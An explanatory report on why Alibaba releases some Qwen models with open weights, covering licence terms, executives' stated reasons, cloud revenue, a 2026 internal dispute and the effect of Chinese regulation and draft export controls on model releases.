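# Alibaba's Qwen: why it releases open-weight models and what it says about safety

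## Which Qwen models has Alibaba opened, and on what terms?

Qwen (Tongyi Qianwen in Chinese) is a family of AI models from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company. It started in April 2023 as a chatbot on limited trial. Alibaba now counts more than 460 Qwen models and over 3 billion downloads, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026). The company's cloud business, Alibaba Cloud, rents out computing power and sells access to Qwen. It reported revenue of RMB41.6 billion, or about $6 billion, for one quarter of early 2026. Joe Tsai chairs Alibaba and Eddie Wu is its chief executive. Zhou Jingren, the chief AI architect, heads the unit that develops the models.

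A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, then run the model on their own machines and retrain it on their own data. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and outsiders use it through an app or an API, a paid connection for other software.

Alibaba calls its downloadable models "open source", but the term overstates how open they are. The training data stays private. The DeepLearning.AI article *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* lists data and methods among the things Alibaba has not disclosed about its largest open release. Some of the licences also restrict who may use the weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of "open source", accepts no licence that discriminates between users or lines of business.

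Apache 2.0, the licence on most Qwen downloads, does meet it. Anyone may use, change, sell and pass on the model without paying a fee. According to the copy of the licence on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, people who redistribute the model must include a copy of the licence, mark the files they changed and keep the existing notices. The grant is irrevocable, so Alibaba cannot withdraw these rights from a model it has already released under the licence.

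### The release record

The first open release, Qwen-7B, came in August 2023. (The "7B" means seven billion parameters, or weights.) Alibaba released it under its own license rather than Apache 2.0. Alibaba Cloud's *Tongyi Qianwen LICENSE AGREEMENT* required a company with more than 100 million monthly users to ask for permission before using the model commercially. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen LICENSE AGREEMENT* of September 2024, which covered the largest Qwen2.5 model, set the same limit. By then most of the smaller models had moved to Apache 2.0.

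| Date | Downloadable | Licence on the downloads | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Qwen-7B | Custom | |
| June 2024 | Qwen2 | Apache 2.0, but custom for the 72B | |
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5 | Apache 2.0, but custom for the 72B and non-commercial for the 3B | The most advanced models |
| January 2025 | | | Qwen2.5-Max |
| April 2025 | Qwen3, up to 235B | Apache 2.0 | |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Next | Apache 2.0 | Qwen3-Max |
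| February 2026 | Qwen3.5 | Apache 2.0 | Qwen3.5-Plus |
| April 2026 | Qwen3.6 (27B and 35B) | Apache 2.0 | Qwen3.6-Plus |
| May 2026 | | | Qwen3.7-Max |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8 (2.4T, Flash-Next and 27B) | Custom for the 2.4T and Flash-Next, Apache 2.0 for the 27B | The full Qwen3.8-Max |
| 16 November 2026 | | | Qwen4-Max |

Alibaba's licensing was most permissive with Qwen3. It released every model in the April 2025 launch, including the largest, under Apache 2.0. In July 2025, Willison praised a run of strong Chinese releases in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”* and noted that the Qwen ones were "all Apache 2".

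Alibaba then stopped releasing the weights of its top models. Qwen3-Max, which has more than a trillion parameters, came out in September 2025 through the API only. In early 2026 Alibaba began routinely releasing open models alongside a stronger closed version. Qwen's dated list of open releases includes eight sizes of Qwen3.5, followed by two Qwen3.6 models in April. The next entry is from August, and the list has no Qwen3.7 models. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, written when that closed model came out, described a continuing shift from open to closed models.

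Alibaba published the weights of a Max model in August. Brand and Lambert (2026), two researchers who track open models, called the release "a rather surprising turn of events" in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*. Qwen wrote on the model card, the page that accompanies the download, that this was the first open release of a Max-class model.

*Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reported the November launch correctly, but the summary attached to the article reads, "Unlike earlier Qwen flagships, its weights stay closed." That contrast holds for Qwen3.8-Max, and arguably for the biggest Qwen3 model at its launch, but not for Qwen2.5-Max, Qwen3-Max or Qwen3.7-Max. Over two years, the August release looks like the exception and Qwen4-Max like a return to Alibaba's usual practice, though someone who knows only the last two launches will see a new move to closed weights.

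Alibaba could still open Qwen4-Max later, but it has not hinted that it will, whereas in July it announced in advance that the Qwen3.8-Max weights would follow. The launch post promises open weights only for smaller Qwen4 models, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a Korean summary. TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*, a Chinese news item from launch day, reports that small and medium-sized models will arrive in stages. None had appeared by 5 December, nineteen days after launch. Alibaba was faster the last two times, releasing the smaller Qwen3.5 models within 14 days of the first and Qwen3.8-27B 12 days after the paid Qwen3.8-Max. But a week's difference is weak evidence of a change of plan, and Alibaba had not promised a date.

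### What the free Qwen3.8-Max leaves out

Alibaba began selling access to Qwen3.8-Max on 2 August 2026 and published weights ten days later under the name Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. The name refers to the model's 2.4 trillion total parameters and the about 95 billion that are active for any one token (a short piece of text). The downloadable version differs slightly from the product Alibaba sells.

The largest difference is that the paid model accepts images and video, while the download accepts only text. The download therefore cannot describe photographs, nor can it look at something it has made, such as a web page, and correct it, as Alibaba trained Qwen3.8-Max to do. The download also has to reason at length before every answer. Users of the paid version can switch this reasoning off, but users of the download can only reduce it, so even a trivial question takes extra computing time.

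The open and paid versions also differ in their context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that the open version lacks the paid model's million-token window. Qwen's specifications, however, give the open version a standard window of 262,144 tokens, which users can extend to about 1.01 million. The paid model offers a million tokens by default and comes with Alibaba's built-in tools. The benchmark scores on the open version's download page are labelled Qwen3.8-Max, with no separate column for the open version, so they may not reflect its performance.

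*Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for serving models, puts the full-precision weights at 4.45 tebibytes and calls for 24 of Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips to run them. Compressing the weights to about four bits each reduces that to eight chips, but few organisations own even eight. Most people who use the open version will therefore rent it from a hosting company, the kind of business that the licence singles out.

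Qwen3.8-27B followed on 14 August. It is roughly a ninetieth of the size, yet it reads images and lets users turn its reasoning off. Alibaba says a compressed copy can run on a laptop.

### The licence on Qwen3.8-Max

The custom licence is close to the permissive MIT licence but adds two conditions. The first is that a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name.

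The second condition is that a business offering "model as a service" or an "AI work assistant" needs a separate licence from Alibaba once its aggregate revenue passes $50 million in any 12 consecutive months. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) and eWeek both report this threshold. The word "aggregate" suggests that everything the business earns counts, not just what it earns from Qwen. Forkast found no geographical restriction. eWeek adds that a company's internal use is exempt, as are some single-purpose tools and tools for fields other than office work.

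The condition's scope depends on the meaning of "model as a service" and "AI work assistant". The Qwen Community License 1.0, which Qwen applied to the smaller Flash-Next model two weeks later, defines both. Model as a service means giving outsiders access to a model, for example through an API, in a way that lets them meaningfully control the inputs, settings or training data. Merely relaying requests to a model that someone else hosts does not count. An AI work assistant is a standalone product mainly for coding or office work. The licence gives Qoder and QwenWork, which Alibaba sells, as examples. Translation tools and shopping assistants fall outside the definition.

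The exemptions that eWeek reports for the Max licence closely match these definitions, so the two documents probably share them. Forkast, however, describes "model as a service" as access in which the provider keeps control of inputs or parameters. The Flash-Next wording gives that control to the customer, which better describes renting out a model.

Flash-Next's terms are stricter in one respect. They have no revenue threshold, so a hosting company of any size needs Alibaba's permission before its first sale. Strangely, a small host may offer the 2.4-trillion-parameter model without permission, but not the much smaller Flash-Next.

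The limit of 100 million users in the 2023 and 2024 licences affected only a few giant consumer services. The new test is of a different kind and covers mid-sized firms if they sell AI. The Next Web's *Alibaba wants to charge the biggest users of its ‘open’ AI model* called the plan a break with Alibaba's general practice of letting companies run its open models on their own infrastructure without paying. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, had a similar clause weeks earlier with a lower threshold of $20 million, as Willison recorded.

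### Three users

Suppose a university wants a model for its researchers. It can use Qwen3.8-27B however it likes, probably on hardware it already has. It can also run Qwen3.8-Max without paying Alibaba, if it can get the chips. Its total revenue may well exceed $50 million, but that alone doesn't trigger the clause, because a university that serves its own staff is not in the business of selling model access. If it began renting out Qwen3.8-Max to local companies, it would have to check the clause again.

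Another example is a start-up that sells a coding assistant and earns $3 million a year. A coding assistant is clearly an AI work assistant, so the clause applies in principle, but at that revenue the firm may build on Qwen3.8-Max and sell the result without displaying Alibaba's name. By the time its revenue passes $50 million, it must negotiate with Alibaba, which sells a competing product. If Alibaba's clause counts the revenue of affiliated companies, as Kimi K3's does, a takeover by a large company would put the start-up over the threshold on the day of the sale. None of these conditions would apply if the firm had built on the 27B model.

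The third user is a cloud host that earns $60 million a year and wants to offer Qwen3.8-Max through its own API. It needs a separate licence before it starts, even if it expects only $1 million of that revenue to come from Qwen. It does not have to display the model's name, because it earns $5 million a month and the attribution rule begins at $20 million a month. It can host Qwen3.8-27B for any number of paying customers without owing Alibaba anything. It can also run Qwen3.8-Max for its own employees, as long as no customer gets access.

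eWeek concludes that the Max licence makes any truly successful enterprise pay a toll eventually. That is too broad. A supermarket chain with a hundred times the host's revenue could put the same weights to work on its own stock planning and never hear from Alibaba.

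## What do Alibaba's leaders say openness is for, and does the business bear them out?

Joe Tsai has argued publicly for open models since at least February 2025. Salmon (2025), in *Alibaba chair Joe Tsai advocates for open-source AI future*, quotes a talk and an opinion piece in the South China Morning Post in which Tsai predicted that open-source models "will lead to the democratisation of AI", because small companies could build useful applications without training their own models. This early version of the argument gave start-ups a good reason to want open models, but it didn't explain why Alibaba should pay to make them or how it would make money.

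Tsai filled the gap a year later, at the World Government Summit in Dubai. According to Alibaba Group's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026), he separated companies that only make models, and struggle to charge for them once they are free, from "full-stack" companies, which also sell cloud computing and applications. A full-stack company can give the model away and earn its money elsewhere. Alibaba already does, Tsai said, because "people are training, developing and running inference for their models on our infrastructure". (Inference means running a trained model to get answers.)

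The other full-stack company in that account, Google, is an awkward example because it keeps its strongest models, the Gemini series, closed. A company that sells computing can afford to give a model away, but the separate claim that doing so brings in more customers is harder to prove.

Eddie Wu came closer to making that claim in September 2025 at Apsara, Alibaba Cloud's annual conference in Hangzhou. According to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, Wu predicted that large models would replace today's operating systems, with people describing what they need in plain language and a model building the software. He argued that these models would run on every kind of device and that calling them through an API, as people do today, is "only a primitive stage". Qwen had therefore "chosen the path of openness" and aimed to become the Android of the AI era with developers' help. Wu also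 predicted that the models would run on a few giant clouds, perhaps five or six worldwide. Alibaba meant to own one of them and had budgeted RMB 380 billion (about $53 billion) over three years for AI infrastructure.

The Android comparison makes the plan look better than it is. Google gives phone makers the core of Android and earns money from the search engine and app store that come with most Android phones outside China, but a Qwen download doesn't come with any Alibaba service. At the same conference, Alibaba also launched Qwen3-Max, which was closed, although Geopolitechs' introduction to the speech calls it open-source. Alibaba Group's summary, *Alibaba Cloud’s Apsara Conference 2025* (2025), quotes Wu as "committed to open-sourcing Qwen" shortly before it presents Qwen3-Max as the main release.

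Zhou Jingren has given a more defensive reason. Pandaily's *The Mind Behind Qwen3*, a translation of an April 2025 interview with the Chinese outlet LatePost, identifies Zhou as Alibaba's main decision-maker on open models. He said Alibaba opened Qwen in 2023 because models would become a basic input to production, openness would spread them faster, and outside developers would help improve the technology. When LatePost asked whether executives had worried about losing sales of closed models, Zhou said there had been no heated debate and that staying closed was the greater risk, since open technology at least catches up with closed technology and often overtakes it. If he is right, a company can charge for a closed model only until a free one matches it, and it may as well supply the free one itself. Unlike Tsai's argument, this one depends on how fast open models catch up.

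### From download to cloud bill

A firm that makes hospital software might download Qwen3.8-27B, try it on an office machine and decide to retrain it on its own documents. Retraining would take more chips than the firm owns, so it would rent some for a few days. Once the product was on sale, every question from a nurse would use computing power, and the firm's bill would grow with its number of customers. Alibaba hopes that the firm will rent chips from Alibaba Cloud, or find the small model too weak and pay for a Max model instead. *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026) gives Qwen3.8-Max's overseas launch price as $2 per million tokens read and $6 per million written. At that price, a service that reads a billion tokens a month and writes 200 million would pay $3,200 a month, before any discounts.

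But the firm owes Alibaba nothing unless it chooses Alibaba's cloud, and nothing in the Apache licence encourages it to do so. It can rent the chips from Amazon or buy its own.

Tsai even recommends running open models on infrastructure other than Alibaba's. In Turin in October 2026, he told founders and investors that open source was "the only way to go" if Europe wanted independence in AI. *Joe Tsai* (Constantin, 2026) summarises his answer as open models trained on European data and run on European infrastructure. A month later he spoke at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, an annual Chinese event whose theme that year was open source. He said there that running an open model in your own data centre keeps your data safe (李, 2026, *AI被闭源控制不能普及怎么办*). Independence and data security are real attractions of Qwen, but users who run it in these ways pay Alibaba nothing for computing. *乌镇峰会观察：中国开源AI大模型持续“圈粉*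 (中新网, 2026) reports that he also cited a Ugandan non-profit that used Qwen to build a model covering 68 African languages. The project is excellent publicity for Qwen, but the non-profit is probably a very small cloud customer, if it is one at all.

Alibaba Cloud also hosts models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, and Zhou told LatePost that a cloud should let customers choose their model. So Alibaba can earn computing revenue from open models that it didn't pay to train. Zhou gives two reasons for training Qwen anyway, both of which would also apply to a closed model: a weak model would hurt the cloud's AI services, and engineers can tune model and cloud together to cut costs.

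None of this refutes Tsai's argument, because an extra download costs Alibaba almost nothing. Suppose 1,000 firms build on a free Qwen model and 950 of them run it elsewhere. If the other 50 become cloud customers who would not otherwise have come, and only 30 of the 1,000 would have paid for a closed version, Alibaba earns more by giving the model away, assuming they all spend similar amounts. Alibaba also loses nothing when the user is a European ministry that would never use a Chinese cloud. Whether openness pays off depends on how many customers it attracts and how many paying customers it loses, and outsiders can't see either number.

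Alibaba usually gives away its small models and charges for its big ones, which suggests that selling computing is not the main purpose of its openness. The smallest models run on a laptop, so they create the least demand for rented chips, and the largest create the most. Wang Tiezhen, who used to work with Chinese developers for Hugging Face, says in DeepTech's *对话前Hugging Face王铁震* (2026) that models which once fitted on a gaming card have grown until ordinary developers can no longer afford to run them. If Alibaba opened models mainly to sell computing, it would be keenest to open the giant ones and to stop rival clouds from hosting them cheaply. It has done roughly that only once, in August, with Qwen3.8-Max, whose licence makes larger hosting companies negotiate.

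Liu Dayiheng, who leads the work on Qwen's language models, has offered an explanation that fits this practice better. *开源开放激发全球创新活力* (崔 and 王, 2026) reports that he said at Wuzhen that many researchers have ideas but lack computing power. Small and medium-sized open models let these researchers experiment cheaply, he said, and they give papers, data and code back to the community. On this account, Alibaba gets free research and a large pool of people who know its models, even if those people never rent its chips.

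### Growth in the cloud

Alibaba's cloud business has grown. The growth rates below come from KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025), Alibaba's account of Tsai's Dubai talk, 北京商报's *云栖搭台 阿里AI等爆款* (2026) and Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth*.

| Quarter | Cloud revenue growth, year on year | Alibaba's top Qwen model |
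|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 26% | Open (Qwen3) |
| July–September 2025 | 34% | Open until late September, then closed (Qwen3-Max) |
| April–June 2026 | 45% | Closed (Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3.7-Max) |
| July–September 2026 | 53% | Closed until August, then open with conditions (Qwen3.8-Max) |

In the latest of these quarters, the cloud business took in RMB 61 billion (about $9 billion). Revenue from AI products was RMB 17.9 billion, more than doubling year on year for the thirteenth quarter in a row.

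The 26% growth that KrASIA cites doesn't establish that the open-source push "has already translated into revenue." The table shows that growth sped up while the top model was open and kept speeding up while it was closed. Openness may have a delayed effect, since a developer who downloads a model in 2025 may not need a large cloud contract until 2026. But the four quarters of data fit equally well with openness having made no difference.

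There are other explanations for the growth. Alibaba was building data centres quickly while companies everywhere wanted more AI, and much of the money has no obvious link to Qwen. In April 2026, Financial Times' *China’s Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI* reported that most of Alibaba's AI cloud revenue came from leasing out GPUs, the chips that train and run models. Paid use of models through the cloud was still a small, low-margin business. Customers who lease GPUs may be running Qwen, running a competitor's model or training their own. On the November 2026 earnings call, Wu listed AI labs' training and inference among the sources of demand, according to the transcript in 中财网's *阿里巴巴电话会：正使用自研芯片训练下一代新模型，AI产品年化收入已超过100亿美元* (2026).

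Alibaba is also short of computing power to sell. Zhou said in 2025 that demand for paid models had outrun supply, and on the November call Wu predicted that global demand for computing would exceed supply for several more years. Wu also lowered next year's guidance for cloud growth from 50% to between 30% and 45%. In *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI*, 王 (2026) links this cut to the computing shortage. A company in that position has little immediate use for a free product that attracts more customers, and good reason to reserve its chips for the customers who pay most.

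The best evidence for Tsai's view comes from Qwen3.8-Max. Liu said at the 2026 Apsara Conference that in its first two months the model's revenue from real users had grown 8.5-fold compared with the previous generation, 北京商报 reports. The weights were public for most of that time, so publishing them did not prevent a surge in paid sales. The free version accepts only text and needs a rack of expensive chips, which probably helped sales of the paid one. The model was also better than its closed predecessor, so the figure doesn't show what Alibaba would have earned by keeping the new model closed.

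Market share is weaker evidence. KrASIA cites the research firm Omdia, which estimated that Alibaba Cloud held 35.8% of China's AI cloud market in the first half of 2025, more than its next three rivals combined. This single figure dates from when Alibaba was at its most open, and it can't show a trend. Meanwhile, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, has become a serious competitor even though it prefers to perfect closed models and open them selectively.

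Downloads have risen even faster than revenue. Alibaba counted 300 million by April 2025, 600 million by that September, a billion by February 2026 and 4 billion by November. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) compares 3 billion Qwen downloads over six months with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta so far in 2026. The Google and Meta figures come from Hugging Face alone, while Alibaba's totals have combined several sites, so the gap may be smaller. One company's servers can also download the same file hundreds of times, and downloads don't in themselves bring in revenue. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, DeepSeek had the most traffic in the last week of October.

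So far the full-stack company does not pay for itself. The cloud business made a profit of about RMB 8.8 billion in the September 2026 quarter, a margin of 14.5%, but the division that includes the AI lab and the Qwen app lost RMB 10.5 billion, as 王 reports, partly because of the cost of answering the app's users. Alibaba also spent money on data centres and chips. 陈 (2026) reports in *阿里最新财报：云外部收入增长64%，下一代超节点产品计划明年一季度推出* that the whole group's free cash flow was minus RMB 34.5 billion for the quarter. Tsai said in Turin that Alibaba uses about $25 billion a year from e-commerce to fund its AI push.

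### The 2026 dispute

That cost caused trouble inside the company. Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead and one of the strongest advocates of openness, left in March 2026. The same month, Wu announced the Alibaba Token Hub, which combines the model developers with the teams selling AI to businesses and consumers. The name suggests the unit's purpose, since Alibaba bills for tokens.

The Financial Times reported in April that senior managers had pressed Lin about the resources going into open models, especially after Chinese rivals released models that beat Qwen at coding. An unnamed person familiar with Alibaba's strategy said that Lin's team had focused too much on benchmark rankings and open source, "which doesn't provide value for the cloud business". Tsai had told the Dubai audience nearly the opposite two months earlier. The two statements are just about compatible, because Alibaba earns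 money when people run models on its cloud but might have earned much the same if Qwen had been closed.

Zhou, who a year earlier had called staying closed the greater risk, took control of the AI division. The Financial Times' unnamed source said he would align model development with the company's revenue goals, but that Alibaba would keep releasing advanced open models in some areas. Alibaba declined to comment. Four months later, it published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. Paid models now came first, as the Financial Times had reported, but Alibaba had not stopped releasing large open models.

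Since then Tsai and Wu have stressed different things. At the 2026 Apsara Conference in September, Wu focused on intelligence becoming a commodity that companies can produce at scale. *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* (李, 2026) reports that he named models, chips and the cloud as the three foundations of Alibaba's strategy. Liu, Lin's successor according to *站上云栖大会主论坛的年轻人* (沈, 2026), presented the sales figures for Qwen3.8-Max. On 3 November Tsai told the Wuzhen conference that AI can spread only through open source, and promised that Alibaba would stay open. Thirteen days later Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights.

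In his opening remarks on the earnings call of 19 November, Wu praised Qwen4-Max and did not mention open source. Later, discussing whether models or applications would matter more, he said that an app without a distinctive, stronger model of its own may struggle to keep its users, and that customers can easily replace one app with another if many run on the same model. 陈 (2026), in *阿里巴巴吴泳铭：倘若多个应用底层都使用相同模型，应用本身可替代性非常高*, reports no comment from him on what this means for releasing weights. But his argument gives a company with its own apps a reason to keep its best model to itself. It is also discouraging for the small companies that Tsai invited, in February 2025, to build their products on open models that every competitor can download too.

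## How far does the Chinese state shape the decision?

Nobody has documented an order from the Chinese government to open a Qwen model. The only known talks were about restricting models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. A secret order to open models would also be hard to reconcile with Alibaba's record, because the company has kept most of its Max models closed and Beijing has not visibly punished it.

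A government can influence a company without giving orders. It can praise and reward openness, write rules that make one kind of release easier than another, or rely on the company remembering the last time it fell out of favour.

### Encouragement

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" opinions, a plan for spreading AI through the economy. In it, the State Council tells officials to "promote a flourishing open-source ecosystem", promises support for open-source communities and asks for projects with international influence. It also encourages universities to count open-source work towards students' credits and teachers' assessments. It encourages companies in general terms to try new ways of using open source, but does not require them to publish weights.

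The five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 had already encouraged companies to open their source code, and the Communist Party's proposals for the current plan, which runs to 2030, call for full implementation of AI Plus. In a 2026 speech on AI, Xi Jinping called for efforts to "encourage open-source AI", as quoted in Sheehan's *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*. Many foreign observers had been looking for signs that Beijing would back away from open weights, but Sheehan found only that one line on the subject and read it as restating existing policy.

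A company can tell from statements like these that openness is welcome. It still decides which models to open, how soon and under what licence, and Alibaba has changed course on these choices several times.

Money would be a stronger incentive, but no subsidy or state contract is publicly known to depend on Alibaba publishing weights. City governments give out vouchers for computing time, but generally to both open and closed projects. Public-sector demand may slightly encourage open releases. In early 2025 many local governments installed DeepSeek's open models on their own servers, which keeps sensitive documents in-house, and an open Qwen model can compete for that work. But a supplier can also install a closed model on a customer's servers under contract, without publishing the weights.

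### Registration and content rules

China's main rules for chatbots are the interim measures on generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in China, including through an API. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent output such as incitement to overthrow the state. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) found that information control is a central goal of China's AI rules.

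Before launch, a service that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, a process usually called registration. Under a technical standard of February 2024, the company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering the listed risks, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample from a separate set of forbidden questions. Outside reviewers complain that Alibaba leaves safety to this kind of regulation.

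The measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, and they do not mention publishing weights. A company in Chengdu that built a homework app on Qwen3.8-27B would have to register the app before the public could use it. A company in Berlin that built the same app for German schools would have no obligations to the Cyberspace Administration. Alibaba does not need to register just to let either company download the model.

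Qwen's own history supports this reading. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen-7B on 3 August 2023 but opened its chatbot to the public only on 13 September, once regulators had cleared it. The order of release is weak evidence by itself, because the weights came out twelve days before the measures took effect. The better evidence is that the weights stayed online for the four weeks when the measures were in force and the chatbot was still waiting to open.

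Regulators cleared the chatbot from Baidu, which kept its models closed at the time, on 31 August, about two weeks before they cleared Alibaba's. The order of approval doesn't suggest that they were rewarding openness.

Registration can still affect an open model indirectly. Under the 2024 standard, any public service built on another company's model had to use a registered one, so a Chinese start-up had good reason to prefer weights whose developer had registered them. A developer that trains one model for both its own chatbot and public download may also build the required refusals into the weights, so foreign users will encounter them too. These are reasons to make a model compliant, but they give Alibaba little reason to release the weights or withhold them.

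China may pass more laws on AI. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* notes that the national legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but that no official draft of a comprehensive law has appeared.

### Alibaba's dependence on Beijing

Alibaba has already experienced the consequences of official displeasure. In October 2020 its co-founder Jack Ma criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Within days they halted what would have been the largest stock market listing in history, that of Alibaba's payments affiliate, Ant Group. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba RMB 18.2 billion (about $2.8 billion) for pressing merchants to sell only on its platforms. Ma largely disappeared from public life.

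On 17 February 2025 Ma was in the front row when Xi met private entrepreneurs in Beijing, and investors took this as a sign that the campaign was over. Xi was courting private business in general. The guests included the founder of DeepSeek, but also the heads of a carmaker and of New Hope, a giant producer of animal feed, so the invitations do not look like a reward for open models.

The argument from dependence is that a company with this history will do what officials like without being told. This is hard to test because there would be no record of any instruction. If the argument is right, though, Alibaba should also avoid going against a policy that the leadership has just endorsed. But it launched the closed Qwen3-Max a month after the State Council praised open source, and the closed Qwen4-Max soon after Tsai's promise at Wuzhen. Either Alibaba was not very afraid or, more likely,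 it knew that officials did not mind. A cautious company could satisfy them by releasing small open models and giving a supportive speech.

US officials suspect that Alibaba's dependence goes much further. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that a White House memo accused the company of helping Chinese military operations against American targets. Alibaba rejected the claims. The Pentagon has also moved to list it among companies with ties to the Chinese military, and Alibaba denies being one. None of these allegations concerns model releases. If anything, they strengthen Tsai's data-security argument for open weights, because they give foreign customers a reason to distrust Alibaba's cloud.

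### Same policy, different choices

Moonshot AI and Alibaba work under the same national policy. On 4 November 2026, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) describes as its flagship. Twelve days later, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts its model in the three-trillion-parameter class, above Qwen4-Max's 2.4 trillion, so size doesn't explain the difference.

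The contrast also fits poorly with Tsai's theory. Moonshot mainly makes models, so by Tsai's reasoning it should find giving them away harder than Alibaba does. Its stated reasons for opening the earlier Kimi K3 were wider access, more innovation and more user control over data, according to 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3全栈开源，创下平台成立以来最快发布增长纪录 月之暗面交上阶段性答卷，资本化进程加速*. The same article also mentions a financial consideration. Moonshot was preparing a last funding round before going public, at a target valuation of $50 billion, and a very popular open model is a good way to get investors' attention, which Alibaba already has.

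The two companies are also less separate than the comparison implies, because Alibaba bought a large stake in Moonshot in 2024. 财联社's *月之暗面全面开源Kimi K3，30分钟登顶开源社区趋势榜* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud had hardware ready to run Kimi K3 the day its weights came out and said it would sell access to the model. Alibaba can therefore earn money from Kimi, as it does from DeepSeek's models, while keeping Qwen4-Max closed.

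Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, argued in 2024 that closed models were stronger and cheaper to run, and that open ones would fall behind. Baidu changed course in February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek's open R1 model became a worldwide success, and published its Ernie 4.5 models that June under Apache 2.0. Li told investors that DeepSeek had shown how much openness helps adoption. All this happened before the AI Plus opinions came out. After they did, Baidu launched its next flagship, Ernie 5.0, as a closed model in November 2025. Baidu faced no known penalty for its years of defending closed models, and ByteDance still prefers them.

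Competition also fits the timing of Alibaba's most surprising release. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and promised to release its weights. Three days later, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 and made the same promise. Even the government's Belt and Road Portal, which praises Chinese models for challenging the "closed" path of Western companies, describes Alibaba as "hot on Moonshot AI's heels". Moonshot's launch can explain why Alibaba acted that week, but Beijing's encouragement can't, because it had been in place for years.

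These comparisons show that national policy leaves companies room to choose. They can't show what the same companies would do without that policy, because every large Chinese developer has had the same encouragement. They also can't rule out private pressure on some companies but not others. Nearly all the large developers release some open-weight models, which could be because state encouragement worked or because they were all copying DeepSeek.

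### The draft export controls

By the summer of 2026, the Chinese government had begun to worry about where the country's open models might end up. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks since June, led by the commerce ministry, on options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Trivium China Podcast describes the government as trying to balance several aims, including having competitive models and limiting security risk.

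On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries published the result, a draft revision of China's list of controlled technologies. Companies may not export technologies the list prohibits, and they need a licence to export those it restricts. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft adds 14 prohibited and 26 restricted technologies, and 23 of the 40 concern AI. The prohibitions cover, for instance, core technology from large models trained on key sensitive national data.

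For Qwen, the restricted category matters more. China Money Network's *China’s Proposal to Restrict Export of AI, Chip, and Solar Technologies* (2026) reports that models with at least two trillion parameters, or with certain leading capabilities, could face restrictions, and gives Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max as models above the size line. What the developer then has to do depends on how the model reaches foreigners:

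| How a model with restricted technology goes abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Foreigners use it through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| The developer has already published the technology | Outside the controls |
| The developer publishes new open weights | Simplified licensing |
| The developer runs it in its own data centre abroad | Simplified licensing |
| The developer installs it for a customer abroad | Ordinary licensing |

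China's domestic rules cover chatbots but not model weights, while the draft export rules do roughly the reverse. The domestic rules cover chatbots because they are about what Chinese users read. The export rules are partly about misuse, such as AI systems that write malicious software by themselves. Misuse is harder to stop once weights are released, because a developer can cut off an API customer but cannot recall a download.

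The public could comment until 15 November. In the meantime, exporters had to register certain transfers with the commerce ministry, a separate process from chatbot registration. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had completed this step for the open release and overseas licensing of several models, including some it had not yet launched (钛媒体, *MINIMAX：完成近期已发布及预期将发布模型的商务部技术出口登记手续*). A social media account linked to the state broadcaster said DeepSeek had done the same (quoted in 第一财经, *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用*, 2026). The account also assured companies that they could carry on selling "as usual" (quoted in Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026). AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) called the registration "state approval", which sounds like a more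 searching review than MiniMax described.

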